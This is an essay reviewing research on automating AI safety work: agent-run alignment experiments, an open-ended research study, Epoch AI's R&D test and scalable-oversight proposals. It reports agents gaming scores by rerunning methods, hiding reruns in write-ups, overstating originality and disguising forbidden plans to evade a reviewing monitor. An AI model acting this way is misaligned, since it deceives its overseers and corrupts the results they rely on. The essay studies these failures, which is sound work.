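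Demski found this plausible partly because of his own attempts to use AI for mathematical research. When he asked for a proof, he often got one that looked convincing but assumed what it was supposed to prove. With newer models, the flaws took him longer to find. That was in early 2025, and AI has since proved famous conjectures in a form that a computer can check line by line. Demski had suggested asking for such proofs when he could no longer judge the argument himself. His example now illustrates what a reliable checker can do more than it illustrates a lasting weakness in AI, but nobody has such a checker for advice about superintelligence.

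A commenter on the post raised a good objection. An AI that produces slop doesn't work very well, so its ideas for improving itself should also sound good but fail. The laboratory would then never get from its sloppy AI to a dangerous one.

Demski answered that people can quickly test whether a change improves an AI in the short term, but not what it does in the long term. Suppose an AI proposes 100 changes to its own training. Sixty don't work, 30 work and are harmless, and 10 work at first but cause serious trouble a year later. A quick test discards the 60 failures and keeps the other 40. The AI improves, so the laboratory has good reason to trust the process, but harmful changes have gone from 10% of those proposed to 25% of those kept. The AI can also train on the quick results, which would make it better at producing proposals that pass the test.

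This reply explains how a sloppy AI could still become more powerful, but it doesn't show that the long-term faults would be catastrophic or that nobody would discover them in time. The commenter also thought slop was the wrong focus, arguing that people can use trial and error to build a superintelligence but not to make it safe, so they will probably be able to build one before they know how to make it safe. If they go ahead anyway, it hardly matters whether their AI assistants gave a convincing wrong answer or admitted that they didn't know. Demski conceded that his position depends partly on laboratories taking "I don't know" as a reason to wait.

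### Safety problems with a fixed test

Some safety research is much easier to check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. The behaviours included deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's false belief. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one chip, received a score and tried again.

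The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't do well by exploiting one weak benchmark. They also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

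For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Using several measures evidently protected against a Goodhart effect much better than using one.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety contributed ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the researchers then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

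Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The people couldn't see a score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities, so the agents had only a low score to beat. The result is stronger evidence that agents can search through many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour, than that their ideas are better.

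The agents also sometimes cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), which the researchers excluded, and none became a reported result. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Some agents copied the format of a benchmark in their training data, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The true rate could be higher, because the final check on suspected cheating used the same model as the agents and may have had the same blind spots.

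### What the fixed test made possible

Chen and colleagues set the benchmarks before the agents started, so no agent could pick a measure that happened to favour its method. Agents also had to describe each method before they saw its score, which prevented them from inventing a reason for the result afterwards. Most importantly, each agent submitted a trained model, and the score depended on how that model behaved, however persuasively the agent had described it.

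People had already done the hardest part by deciding what to measure. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what safety researchers are aiming for, and counts benchmark design as conceptual work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company's announcement of the study, acknowledges that the success of safety research is extremely hard to measure, while tests can quantify common failures. A model could do well on all ten and still have a fault that nobody has written a test for.

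Another experiment is closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, because a weaker model helped to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's score on an automated safety audit to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full safety training scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence of safety than the results on unseen benchmarks.

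### Research without an answer key

Agents do worse when they have to decide what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent based on Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

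The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was poor. One agent was looking for a way to detect when the data a model receives has changed in character. It tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

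Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the lead agents caught all five cases in which a helper had invented or misreported a result. These results are encouraging about the agents' honesty, but they don't remove the danger for safety research, where a negative result is often the reassuring one. Suppose a test detects only 20% of scheming models. An agent that runs a few such tests and accurately reports that it found no sign of scheming could still give people the wrong impression.

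AI reviewers noticed many of the problems and never recommended acceptance in the agents' own reviews. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviewers could help train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

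The sample is small. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain all of them.

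Epoch AI, a research group, found less honest reporting in a task that did have a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may have contributed to its result.

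Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If scores vary at random, the best of 20 runs of a useless method will be about 1.9 standard deviations above that method's average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both also made their methods sound more original than they were.

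This trick made up most of the cheating in the study by Chen and colleagues, so a fixed score doesn't prevent it. People need to see how many attempts it took to get a result, or rerun the winning method themselves. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which reduces the value of delegating it.

Newer models did better at Epoch AI's task but still fell short of the human method, which they had probably seen in training. AI research ability is improving fast, so these results will soon be out of date. They do suggest that agents could become very productive at raising safety scores before anyone can rely on the agents to judge what those scores mean.

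### Learning from easier tasks

One proposed solution is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it might learn to design better ones. An agent that predicts well may have learned a good deal about why models lie, but it has learned only to predict what the existing tests measure, including their mistakes.

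The deeper problem is that researchers can't find out whether the skill has carried over without judging the agent's work on the hard task, which they couldn't do in the first place. Good writing by AI isn't strong evidence that skills will transfer, because people can judge writing fairly well and developers can train on those judgements directly. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could develop a theory that reliably predicts what models will learn from a given kind of training, or they could get better at judging the hard task.

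### Breaking up the judgement

Scalable oversight is an attempt at the second of these, usually by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about a claim until they reach one disputed step that a person can settle. If that step decides the argument, the person doesn't need to follow the rest.

Some of the smaller questions may still be too hard for a judge. For example, the judge may have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed small model reveals about a far more capable one, and experts may disagree. Splitting the problem helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established whether this is true of safety research.

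Existing methods also have no good way to combine correlated answers. In the example of the ten studies, a judge who allowed for the doubtful theory could correctly conclude that each study, taken alone, multiplies the odds of safety by 2.5. Applying that factor ten times would still give odds of about 38,000 to 1, when the right figure is about 40 to 1. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check, which would leave fewer correlations to track.

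Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* because the work can happen in stages. Agents would first do a huge amount of research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Much of it would be about oversight and how training generalises, so it could help people automate the conceptual work later. The results on the ten known failures suggest that the first stage is becoming practical. Carlsmith concedes that research into making AI more powerful may be inherently easier to automate than research into making it safe, and therefore thinks that restraint in building more powerful AI is extremely important.

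Researchers can test oversight methods before the stakes are so high. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents questions that people answered too recently for the answers to be in the agents' training data. Non-experts could also try to judge work with AI help, while experts who know the right answer check their judgments. In a third exercise, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with the help of other agents. This would give a detection rate for safety research, which nobody now has, though the rate would apply only to the kinds of error that the first team and its agent thought to hide.
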